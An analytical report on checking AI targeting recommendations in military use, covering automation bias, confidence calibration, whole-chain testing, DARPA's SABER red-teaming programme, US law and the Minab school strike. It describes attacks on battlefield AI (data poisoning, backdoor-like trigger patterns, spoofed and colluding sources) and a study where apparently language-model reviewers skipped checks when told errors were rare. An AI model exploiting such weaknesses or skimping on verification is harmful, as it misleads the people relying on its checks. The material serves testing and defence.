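One such condition is a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Pfaff draws on similar work by John Zerilli and others to argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. A good detector can still lead to fewer wrong strikes overall, even if people catch a smaller share of its errors, so this isn't a reason for an army to prefer a worse one.

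Reviewers also check less when they believe errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with reviewers that appear to have been language models rather than people. The researchers told the reviewers that a drafter made errors 3 per cent of the time, when the true rate was 30 per cent. The reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of the documents. When given the true rate, the reviewers looked something up every time and no wrong figure got through. People may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to test how officers respond when a supplier's accuracy figures are out of date.

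The way the screen presents advice also affects accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when people saw the model's judgement with either a confidence score or its evidence and reasoning, they became significantly less accurate on the cases it got wrong. In the worst arrangement, their odds of a correct answer fell by about half, which would take someone who is right 60 per cent of the time without help down to about 41 per cent. When the researchers withheld the model's judgement, they found no statistically significant loss.

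*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which the model was unsure. Seeing the model's two best answers helped them on the 46 questions the model got right, but didn't meaningfully help on the 76 it got wrong. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers didn't show this pattern.

The results are less discouraging in law. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that reviewers of court cases followed some of the AI's mistakes but caught most of them. They gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors.

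These findings support splitting the brigade's review into a series of small questions. The officer first looks at the drone picture without the yellow box and records what it shows. The screen then shows the detector's label, and if the two disagree, the picture gets another look. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends recording a judgement first, and scheduling regular practice without the machine so that reviewers can still do the task themselves.

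It also proposes seeded faults, which are known errors that supervisors add to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. In a targeting system, software would have to stop a seeded fault from becoming an order even if the reviewer approved it. *Counting the Bandages* warns that seeded faults can overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

Approval records can also help test whether reviewers are catching errors. If 60 reviewers share 1,000 recommendations a day, each reviews about 17 a day, or 350 in three weeks. If 2 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, the chance that all 350 are correct is 0.98³⁵⁰, or less than one in a thousand. A reviewer who approved all of them has almost certainly approved at least one that was wrong.

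Some staff will eventually propose skipping review because the system has been right so often. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule that this would require about 3/q error-free audits on the same kind of task, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. If the acceptable rate is one wrong strike in 1,000, that means about 3,000 audits without an error. The rule assumes that conditions stay the same, so an enemy that changes its camouflage can quickly make those audits irrelevant.

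### The Air Force's DASH trials

The software discussed so far has mostly described a vehicle. In 2025, the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials tested software that writes courses of action, which are plans for using particular aircraft and weapons against particular targets.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the second trial, AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Not all the AI plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He said people would still have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, and he expected later versions to do better.

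An Air University release describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with human performance. This is compatible with Claude's account if the human plans also contained many errors. The release adds that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. To check one company's solutions in the same hour, twenty reviewers would have at most 12 seconds for each. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. At 70 per cent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones.

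The third trial produced more impressive results. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met the standard. These figures compare the best software with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) also notes that Air Force training doesn't usually cover such a scenario. Organisers added weather problems by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include them, so the trial was a limited test of the kind of mistake Claude had described.

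Even so, the results weaken the assumption that a human check always makes a plan safer. If officers produce valid plans only half the time in an unfamiliar situation, they may reject good machine plans or turn them into bad ones. Checking a plan may be easier than writing one, but the published results don't include how often officers recognised the invalid AI plans. Henley reports that operators' trust rose during the trial, which is good only if their ability to find the remaining errors also improved.

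### What a confidence score means

A reviewer with little time will naturally look at the confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers:

P(correct | score = s) = s.

If a calibrated detector gives 100 vehicles a score of 0.95 for being launchers, about 95 of them are launchers. Testers can check this by grouping past detections by score and counting how many were right in each group. But calibration holds only for conditions like those in the test. It is also an average, so a detector's scores can be too high in snow and too low in sunshine and still look calibrated overall.

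Suppose that in the tests, 19 of every 20 vehicles with a score of 0.95 were launchers and one was a covered lorry, giving odds of 19 to 1. It is now timber season around the farm, and there are ten times as many covered lorries for each launcher as in the test set. If nothing else has changed, the odds fall to 1.9 to 1, or a probability of about 66 per cent. The detector still shows 0.95 because it has no information about the timber season.

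A score can stay high when the inputs are false. The detector's score measures how closely the pixels match its training examples of launchers, so a good decoy scores high. A spoofed drone position doesn't lower the detector's score, and an outdated target entry can raise the ranker's score.

A source's label can influence people as much as a number. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the source was described as having "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. Giving more weight to a tested source is sensible if the label is accurate. The brigade's screen should therefore show the conditions behind a score, such as "tested on uncovered vehicles in summer", and show separately whether the drone's position and the age of the database entry have passed their checks.

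### Pfaff's case for judging fit

A calibrated score for "this is a launcher" doesn't settle whether the brigade should strike it. Pfaff's argument that provenance helps least with plans and predictions depends on this difference between identifying a target and deciding what to do about it. A person can, at least in principle, check a vehicle's identity and retrain the detector if it was wrong. A plan has no correct answer to check against in advance, and its result may not show whether it was sound, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a false correlation can succeed.

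Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution and always leave some uncertainty. A launcher's location is a puzzle, while the best response to it is closer to a mystery. For such questions, Pfaff recommends abductive reasoning, which means choosing the most plausible explanation and revising it as evidence arrives.

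Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, proposes judging whether people, models and data together fit their environment well enough to help commanders understand and adapt. He lists thirteen measures in three groups. The questions in the last column apply them to the launcher case.

| Kind of fit | Measures | Question for the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Fidelity, efficiency and survivability, scalability and flexibility, detection of anomalies and trends, representation of uncertainty, intelligibility | Can the officer see how old the satellite image is and how uncertain the label is? |
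| Inferential | Plausibility, coherence, contextual fit, action-guiding value | Does "preparing to fire" explain the evidence better than "hiding" or "passing through"? |
| Output and adaptive | Output quality, responsiveness to feedback, capacity to reassess | Do the staff and the software change their approach after a wrong strike? |

To measure plausibility, staff list competing explanations, including the possibility that nothing unusual is happening. They then score how well each one explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence. Action-guiding value combines such scores and compares them with the commander's threshold for acting. Pfaff doesn't give a formula for the threshold, but a simple one follows from weighing the benefit B of hitting a real launcher against the harm L of hitting something else. Striking has a positive expected value if

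p > L / (L + B),

where p is the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. If the harm is twice the benefit, the threshold is 67 per cent, and the timber-season estimate of 66 per cent falls just short.

The measures are a useful list of questions, but several depend on subjective scores, and Pfaff concedes that a full assessment is possible only after the decision has been carried out. He therefore proposes scoring each cycle and watching the trend. This may help a staff that makes hundreds of similar decisions, but it is much less useful to an officer who has to decide about one farm tonight.

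In their memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting, for one named person to be accountable for each engagement, and for systems to keep logs and readable reasoning. Split across six stages, the average of 28.8 minutes leaves less than five minutes for each. The review requirement is therefore credible only if the army also limits the number of recommendations or adds many more reviewers.

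Verification deserves priority over fit because a plan based on a false picture of the present, such as a lorry mistaken for a launcher, is bad however plausible it seems and however well the staff reason about it. Pfaff also draws the line between descriptions and predictions too sharply. If a system predicts that launchers will fire within an hour and gives each prediction a probability of 70 per cent, staff can check whether about 70 per cent of them do. But the brigade strikes many of them first, so nobody can learn whether those would have fired. The launchers it leaves alone may be the less threatening ones, which would make them a biased sample.

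Pfaff is right, however, that checking every input doesn't settle the final decision. A reviewer who has confirmed all five inputs still has to decide whether the strike is worth making. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require an army to attack them all. He fears that systems able to propose 50 lawful targets a day, where people might once have found 100 in a year, will weaken armies' restraint even if every target is correctly identified.

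### When a check fails or time runs out

An unfinished check leaves the brigade with more choices than striking or doing nothing.

| Choice | When it suits the launcher case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A compulsory check failed, such as the search for civilians | The launcher may fire or drive away |
| Seek a fresh observation | A thermal camera or scout can get a view in time | Another unit loses the drone or scout |
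| Limit the action | The threat is plausible but unconfirmed | The launcher remains intact |
| Use manual methods | The software or its shared data may be compromised | Staff can handle far fewer targets |

Delaying a strike to check an AI's recommendation can lead to deaths. If the target is a missile launcher, it may fire and kill people while a drone is still on its way to look. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, describes the dilemma in a crisis between states, where waiting may give up an advantage but acting may be a miscalculation. Watson concludes that armies need speed but also have to regulate it.

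A calculation can show when a fresh observation is worth the delay. Let g be the chance that the launcher fires or escapes in the meantime, c the chance that the new observation confirms a real launcher, and m the chance that it mistakes a lorry for one. The expected values are

strike now: p·B − (1 − p)·L

look first: p·c·(1 − g)·B − (1 − p)·m·L.

Holding without reviewing the recommendation has a value of zero. The benefit B includes the lives saved by stopping the missile. The table uses B = 1, c = 0.9, m = 0.1 and g = 0.3.

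| Chance of a launcher | Harm of a wrong strike | Strike now | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 2 | −0.02 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 2 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 95% | 20 | −0.05 | 0.50 |

At 66 per cent, looking first is clearly better, even with a 30 per cent chance of losing the launcher. At 95 per cent, the expected loss from the delay outweighs the value of the information. If a family may be in the farmhouse and the harm rises to 20, looking first is better again. These values are invented, and this kind of calculation can compare only lawful options. It doesn't justify skipping a feasible check for civilians.

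Taking a limited action often keeps more options open than holding. The brigade can keep a drone over the vehicle, aim a gun without firing, and move its own troops under cover. If the vehicle raises a missile, the evidence has changed and the gun is ready. If a farmer climbs out of the cab, the troops have lost a few minutes. The gun crew also needs a way to cancel the strike. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls for a tested halt that works before the consequences occur, so a stop order that takes three minutes to reach the crew is too late if they fire after one minute.

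Falling back on manual methods is difficult. If 20 people using Maven can match a cell of 2,000, as in the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, the same 20 working by hand might handle only about ten of the day's 1,000 recommendations. They need recent practice, and they need to know in advance which ten matter most. They also have to start from data outside the suspect system, because copying its target entries onto a paper map would preserve the error.

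Commanders should decide in advance what to do if time runs out before a recommendation has been fully checked. A scenario on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, gives a commander ninety seconds to judge a recommendation from a partner's model that the commander can't fully audit. In the launcher case, that would be enough time to check the friendly positions and little else. For a strike on a farm, the default should be to hold fire and keep watching. For an interceptor aimed at an incoming missile, waiting may be more dangerous than firing, so the staff would have to do most of the checking before the missile appears.

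## Testing the system and assigning responsibility for its data

To choose a sensible default for when time runs out, commanders need to know how often the system is wrong and which faults it fails to flag. That requires testing the whole system before a unit depends on it, and someone has to be responsible for running the tests.

### Why testing the model alone isn't enough

A developer usually tests a detector on labelled images that arrive complete and on time, with the correct drone position and an unaltered target database. In the launcher case, a detector could label 98 per cent of such images correctly, and the system could still recommend firing at the wrong field because other software had attached an old position to a new picture. Bastian, who manages the SABER red-team programme, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on these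 risks had been "overly focused on the model".

The Pentagon's technology readiness levels, its usual scale of technical maturity, have a similar weakness. They run from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in operations. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a model could reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Machinery tends to fail in repeatable ways, so one successful demonstration is fair evidence that the next will succeed, but a detector that works in clear weather may fail in fog. Browne and Bailey therefore expect an AI system to need thousands of test cases where a physical system might need only a few. They also want separate assessments of the data, the organisation's controls and the operators' training.

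### A test of the whole chain

A whole-chain test runs the sensors, network, database, models and display together, while officers review the output at the pace they would face in war. On a range, the testers know where every launcher, lorry and decoy is, so they can mark each recommendation right or wrong. They run scenes with clean data, then repeat them with one fault at a time. If the advice for a scene is right with clean data and wrong with stale data, they know the stale data caused the error.

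| Condition | What the testers do | What the system should do | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Supply all five inputs correctly | Distinguish the launcher from the lorry | Wrong recommendations and false alarms |
| Missing data | Withhold the friendly positions | Report the gap and hold back advice to strike | Runs in which advice appears without a warning |
| Stale data | Supply an hour-old drone picture | Use the time of observation and flag its age | Wrong recommendations before the alarm |
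| One false source | Have one device with valid keys report a launcher that isn't there | Ask for a different kind of evidence | Time to trace and withdraw |
| Colluding sources | Have two devices agree on the false launcher, then three, then four | Flag that no independent sensor confirms it | Smallest number that produces wrong advice |
| Lost connection | Cut the link to headquarters and revoke a key meanwhile | Show when it last checked for revocations | Recommendations that rely on the revoked key |

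The testers should count advice to strike something that isn't a launcher separately from failures to report a real one. If they counted only the first, a system that never advised a strike would get a perfect score. They should also count alarms in the clean runs, because a system that flags everything will catch every fault.

The time needed to withdraw a false input has three parts:

T = time to notice + time to trace + time to deliver the warning.

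If a headquarters receives 42 recommendations an hour and one in five uses a false target entry, 8.4 recommendations are affected each hour until every unit has been warned. If the staff need 60 minutes to notice the error, 5 to trace it and 25 to warn the last unit, the total is about 13. Tracing the error instantly would reduce that total by less than one, while halving the time to notice it would reduce it by about four. The test result is realistic only if the staff don't know when a fault is coming. The testers should also record how many strikes a unit would have carried out before the warning arrived.

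Faults also occur together in war. An enemy who sends false positions may also jam the link that would carry the correction, so the final test runs should combine the most plausible pairs of faults.

### What 300 trials without a failure can prove

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

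(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If testers see no failures in 300 trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.99 per cent. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent. If a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations a day, even a 1 per cent failure rate would mean ten wrong recommendations a day. Testing all six conditions to this standard takes 1,800 trials.

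The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but trials on a range seldom are. If testers run 30 trials at each of ten sites, the trials at one site share its light, weather and vehicles. As with reports whose errors are correlated, this reduces the evidence they provide. If the correlation between results at the same site is 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to only 77 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 4 per cent. Adding sites and seasons therefore improves the evidence more than repeating runs at the same place.

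Random trials also estimate an average over the scenes in the test, and an enemy can change which scenes occur. Like a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes the detector miss launchers could be too rare to appear in 300 random trials. Once the enemy discovers it and paints it on every launcher, the detector misses all of them. The limit of 1 per cent was correct for ordinary scenes but cannot be applied to scenes an enemy would choose, so testers have to search for failures in those scenes as an enemy would.

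### DARPA's SABER programme

SABER is DARPA's attempt to organise such a search for battlefield AI. DARPA (2025) presented companies with the hypothesis that a red team with specialised tools and methods can assess these systems better than one without them. Bastian planned two nine-month exercises, each with four week-long events. The red team would use only existing tools at the first event, to provide a baseline, and add new ones at the later events in months three, six and nine.

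In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make helicopter-type drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The red team starts without passwords, planted backdoors or copies of the models, which many laboratory studies give the attacker. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the exercises will compare several levels of inside knowledge and include poisoned data in retraining. The results will also cover decisions by a human supervising the machine.

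The programme scores the red team with the formula

E = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights w depend on the exercise. The target is a 40 per cent increase in E between the first event and the last.

In an invented example, a vehicle that averages 12 kilometres an hour under attack instead of 20 has a P of 0.6. With T = 0.3, C = 0.2 and equal weights of ⅓, E is 2.7, so the target is 3.8. The red team could reach it by cutting the sum of T and C from 0.5 to about 0.19, without slowing the vehicle further. An attack with lower T and C is worth knowing about, but an army deciding whether to field the vehicle also needs to see P separately.

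SABER excludes language models and cyberattacks on command posts, so even full results would not cover the brigade's intercept summary or the software that merges its reports. It assesses weaknesses and does not develop defences, although the red team will share its findings with the systems' developers.

The contracts came later than the original timetable suggested. Proposals were due in May 2025, but BAE Systems received its $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. The plan allows four months for preparation, eighteen for the exercises and two for the final reports. If the 24 months started between February and May 2026, the ground-vehicle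 exercise will end between February and May 2027, and the drone exercise between November 2027 and February 2028.

No results were public by early December 2026, and some may never be. The events require a secret-level clearance, and participants need DARPA's approval to publish.

DARPA publicly demonstrated four autonomous vehicles of a related kind at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026, according to 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), a report from a Taiwanese outlet. An operator received a satellite image of a simulated threat and sent the vehicles to look. One spotted a possible target and stopped, and a human then fired a simulated rocket that hit a target about 300 yards away. The test linked several parts of the chain, but the account mentions no attempt to deceive the vehicles, so it isn't evidence of how they would cope with an enemy. DARPA planned more tests with soldiers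 for December.

### How accuracy figures mislead

An accuracy figure depends on the test that produced it, and a supplier has an incentive to choose an easy test. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) illustrates this with two invented stories about radars that detect small drones.

In one story, a start-up with the best test scores wins a police contract. It has trained and tested its model only on fixed-wing drones and hasn't made that clear. Attackers then fly a drone with rotors over a public event, and the radar misses it. In the other story, an army demands at least 85 per cent accuracy. The manufacturer uses only data from clear weather, and an employee manipulates the data to reach the threshold. When the army asks how the tests were done, the manufacturer refuses to answer, citing trade secrets. A hailstorm then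 triggers the radar too early, the commander fires, and there is no time to reload before the real attack destroys the base.

A test score can hide a weakness even when none of the data is false. If a radar detects 92 per cent of drones in clear weather and 22 per cent in hail, it scores 85 per cent on a test set in which one tenth of the cases involve hail. In a week when half the attacks come in hail, it detects 57 per cent. Selecting which test results to report can also hide a weakness. If a poor model has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test by luck, a supplier who runs 20 independent tests has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to show the buyer.

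Janssens and Middeldorp propose that suppliers register their test designs in advance, register any later updates, and explain their choice of data. This would expose discarded tests and untested weather conditions. The army should keep the register confidential, because a list of untested conditions would also help an enemy.

They also argue that tampering with accuracy figures is very difficult or impossible to discover afterwards, and that commanders have to be able to trust the results blindly. Both claims go too far. The army in the story could itself have tested the radar in bad weather without access to any trade secret. A commander who knew that nobody had tested the radar in hail could have treated its warning more cautiously. The two stories show how the problem could arise, but not how often it does.

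The latest public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures measure object labelling, so they don't mean that 40 per cent of strikes were wrong. They also don't show how well analysts did with Maven's help, which matters more for a headquarters that uses both. The software has changed a great deal since, and outsiders can't tell whether the gap has closed. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has no independent benchmark for measuring it.

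### What US law requires

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the Pentagon several duties relevant to these tests. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy on AI security, with standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that covers data poisoning, tampering and insider threats, and rules that make contractors follow it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) creates a team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to write a common framework for assessing AI models.

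| Duty | Section | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security policy | 1512 | 16 June 2026 | Unclear from public sources |
| Report to Congress on security gaps | 1512 | 31 August 2026 | Unclear from public sources |
| Progress report on the contractor framework | 1513 | 16 June 2026 | Unclear from public sources |
| Assessment team | 1533 | 1 June 2026 | Not set up by August, according to Kane and Chaudhry |
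| Lead organisations for areas of AI use | 1533 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assessment framework | 1533 | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assessment of all major AI systems | 1533 | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

The Pentagon must submit these reports to congressional committees, not to the public, so the lack of public confirmation doesn't mean that it missed the deadlines under sections 1512 and 1513.

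Section 1533 counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven easily qualifies, but a ranking model that only one targeting cell uses may not. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. They also note that the section sets no performance thresholds and that its timetable is slow compared with the release of new models.

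None of the three sections mentions the age or accuracy of the live data that a fielded system receives, either. Section 1513 covers the data that developers use to build a system, and section 1533 concentrates on models. A detector could pass every required assessment even if nobody had reviewed the target database used alongside it for years.

### The power to waive tests

In January 2026, before any of these deadlines, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that put speed first. It created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. Under the strategy, the department must also adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statement that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

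The board can't cancel the duties in the 2026 act, but section 1533 leaves the test procedures to a framework that isn't due until June 2027. Until then, the board may waive many of the Pentagon's testing rules. Section 1061 of the act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, but not when it waives other testing rules. Section 1507 bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests unless it first gives Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

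A rule also has little effect if nobody is available to carry it out. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The separate office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a congressional audit cited in Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The department had 378 reported uses of AI at that time, according to the audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

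The auditors also surveyed ten of these uses. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that respondents in four cases said no requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and respondents in three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. Ten selected cases can't establish a rate for all 378, but they show that the department's principles don't reliably become requirements for individual projects.

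### Faster fielding or stricter testing

Critics sometimes underrate the case for faster approval. Permission to run software on a military network can take 12 to 18 months, while suppliers update frontier models every few months or weeks, so reviewers may approve a version that nobody uses any more. An old model also makes mistakes that its replacement would avoid. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, argues in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that moving the office under the department's research chief lets it work much faster. Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that the Army opened Project Gatekeeper in October 2026 to speed up software approval and plans to add frontier AI models to its security testing.

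Advocates of stricter testing can point to the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. Operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system, and an official review found that they had no way to question the sensors when the system's assumptions failed. Kane and Chaudhry stress that Patriot was a mature system with decades of testing behind it, whereas the Pentagon is fielding language models within weeks. The example also shows that years of testing don't guarantee safety if the tests leave out important conditions.

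How long a test should take depends on what it prevents. In an invented case, a new detector would avoid four errors a day compared with the old one, but has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would cause 1,000 extra errors before anyone noticed. A test that catches every such fault saves 100 errors on average, so it is worth up to

100 / 4 = 25 days of delay.

If the test catches only half of the faults, the limit falls to about 12 days. An 18-month review would cause far more errors than it prevented, but skipping a two-week test could do the same. Where one error could kill civilians, the calculation has to weight errors by their harm.

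To reduce the conflict, Kane and Chaudhry suggest provisionally granting security accreditation, which establishes whether a program endangers the network, and monitoring the software afterwards. They would keep capability testing independent and repeat it for each new version to establish whether the program does what its supplier claims. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, but the distinction between security and capability holds regardless, because a secure program can still mistake lorries for launchers.

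The proposal depends on independent testers, and Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has too few. They want Congress to fund university and federal research centres to do some of the testing. An army can also shorten the wait by running a new model beside the old one without showing staff the new model's advice. Testers can then compare the two on live data without risking a wrong strike.

### Dividing responsibility

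No single party can verify the whole chain behind the advice to the brigade.

| Party | What it can best verify | Example from the launcher case |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Whether a record is correct and current | The missile shelters are now barns |
| Vendor | How a model performs in stated conditions | The detector confuses covered lorries with launchers |
| Integrator | Whether the parts work together | The ranker receives the time of observation, not of sending |
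| Commander | Whether the system's use matches the tests, and whether staff complete their checks | Nobody tested the detector during timber season |

Most gaps arise where one party hands software or data to another. A vendor might retrain the detector so that it is more accurate but scores a typical launcher at 0.7 instead of 0.9. If the integrator's ranker still discards anything below 0.8, real launchers disappear from the screen, even though the ranker works as designed. Similarly, the imagery archive may record when each picture was taken, but a program that converts the files for the ranker may drop that field, so the ranker can't check the date.

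Contracts cause other gaps. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because it didn't secure the rights from its vendors. In that case, the data owner may find an error that only the vendor is allowed to correct. Browne and Bailey recommend settling data rights and performance terms in the contract so that the military can inspect and update the model. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) distinguishes purchases that an agency directs from those that vendors drive. Vendor-driven purchases need particular care because the supplier may otherwise choose both the product and the test used to evaluate it.

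Making one party responsible for everything is simpler, but that party may be unable to check everything. The commander who decides how to use the system can't inspect a vendor's training data, and an integrator who can test the connections can't visit the farm to see whether the shelters are barns. Janssens and Middeldorp place the duty to demand trustworthy tests on the government, or on the coalition's members in a NATO operation, rather than on the commander. They suggest building NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI into the requirements. This is fair to a commander who received a false accuracy figure, but it shouldn't excuse one who ignored a clear warning about hail.

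A coalition adds handovers between countries. One ally may supply the drone image, another the detector and a third the gun. If each country tests only its own part, nobody tests the recommendation that the parts produce together.

The Pentagon also divides the work internally between its central AI office, which writes the guidance on responsible AI, and the services and agencies, which carry it out. The council that coordinates them didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter that defines its members' roles, according to audit findings in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that collaboration would have helped solve problems they ran into during that gap. The Pentagon has accepted the auditors' recommendations to define these roles and address the staff shortage.

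A workable arrangement gives each party written duties and makes one named official responsible for accepting the whole chain. That official needs the power to refuse an update, and every party has to report changes before they take effect. A new model, data source or score threshold should trigger a repeat of the whole-chain tests it could affect.

Clear duties also help investigators trace a mistake. Janssens and Middeldorp warn that errors can accumulate until nobody can tell where the failure began. If each party keeps its versions, settings and test records, investigators can rerun the recommendation and correct one part at a time. If the advice to strike disappears only when they correct the database entry, the false entry was decisive. If either correcting the entry or repairing the detector would have prevented that advice, both the data owner and the vendor have something to fix.

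## The Minab school strike as a test of these checks

Outsiders can't rerun the targeting decision behind the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, because the Pentagon has not published its records. But news reports contain enough detail to work out how the main checks would have treated the faulty target entry.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. In April the prosecutor of Minab County gave a total of 156 dead, including 120 pupils.

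Other counts are higher. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) put the toll at 165 or more, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put it at 175 or more. The highest figure, 182, comes from Iranian state media, which counted 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The prosecutor said 168 was an earlier total for all the dead, so state media may have mistaken it for the number of children. The two lower counts are more reliable because they are based on named victims.

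### How the target entry went out of date

Nearly everything public about the cause of the strike comes from unnamed officials. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, relays Bloomberg's September account of the Pentagon's internal review. The New Arab relays a July CNN report that cites three unnamed sources. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times article that appears to be Bloomberg's own reporting, so it does not independently confirm Erfan's account. Some of CNN's sources may also be Bloomberg's.

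| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the naval base share one compound | Satellite images |
| 2016–2017 | Walls and a separate entrance cut the school off from the base | Satellite images |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings are visible | Satellite image |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed officials (Bloomberg); one CNN source gives a similar account |
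| 2020 | The Government Accountability Office criticises long-standing faults in the database | Published audit |
| Before the strike | The Pentagon cuts its civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent | Bloomberg |
| Before the strike | Senior officers ignore warnings to re-verify old entries | Three unnamed sources (CNN) |
| 28 February 2026 | US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Several news reports |

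The images show when the walls went up, but not when the building became a school.

The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees, is at the centre of the US targeting system. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. Records on Iran's navy were also unlikely to be updated often. The New York Times (2026) reported that the agency had historically given the navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

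The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls and playground markings had been visible for at least a year. The file may therefore have contained a picture of a school that nobody recognised as one. Analysts reportedly reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. Alternatively, they may have worked from older pictures. Newer imagery would solve that problem, but not necessarily a failure to recognise the school.

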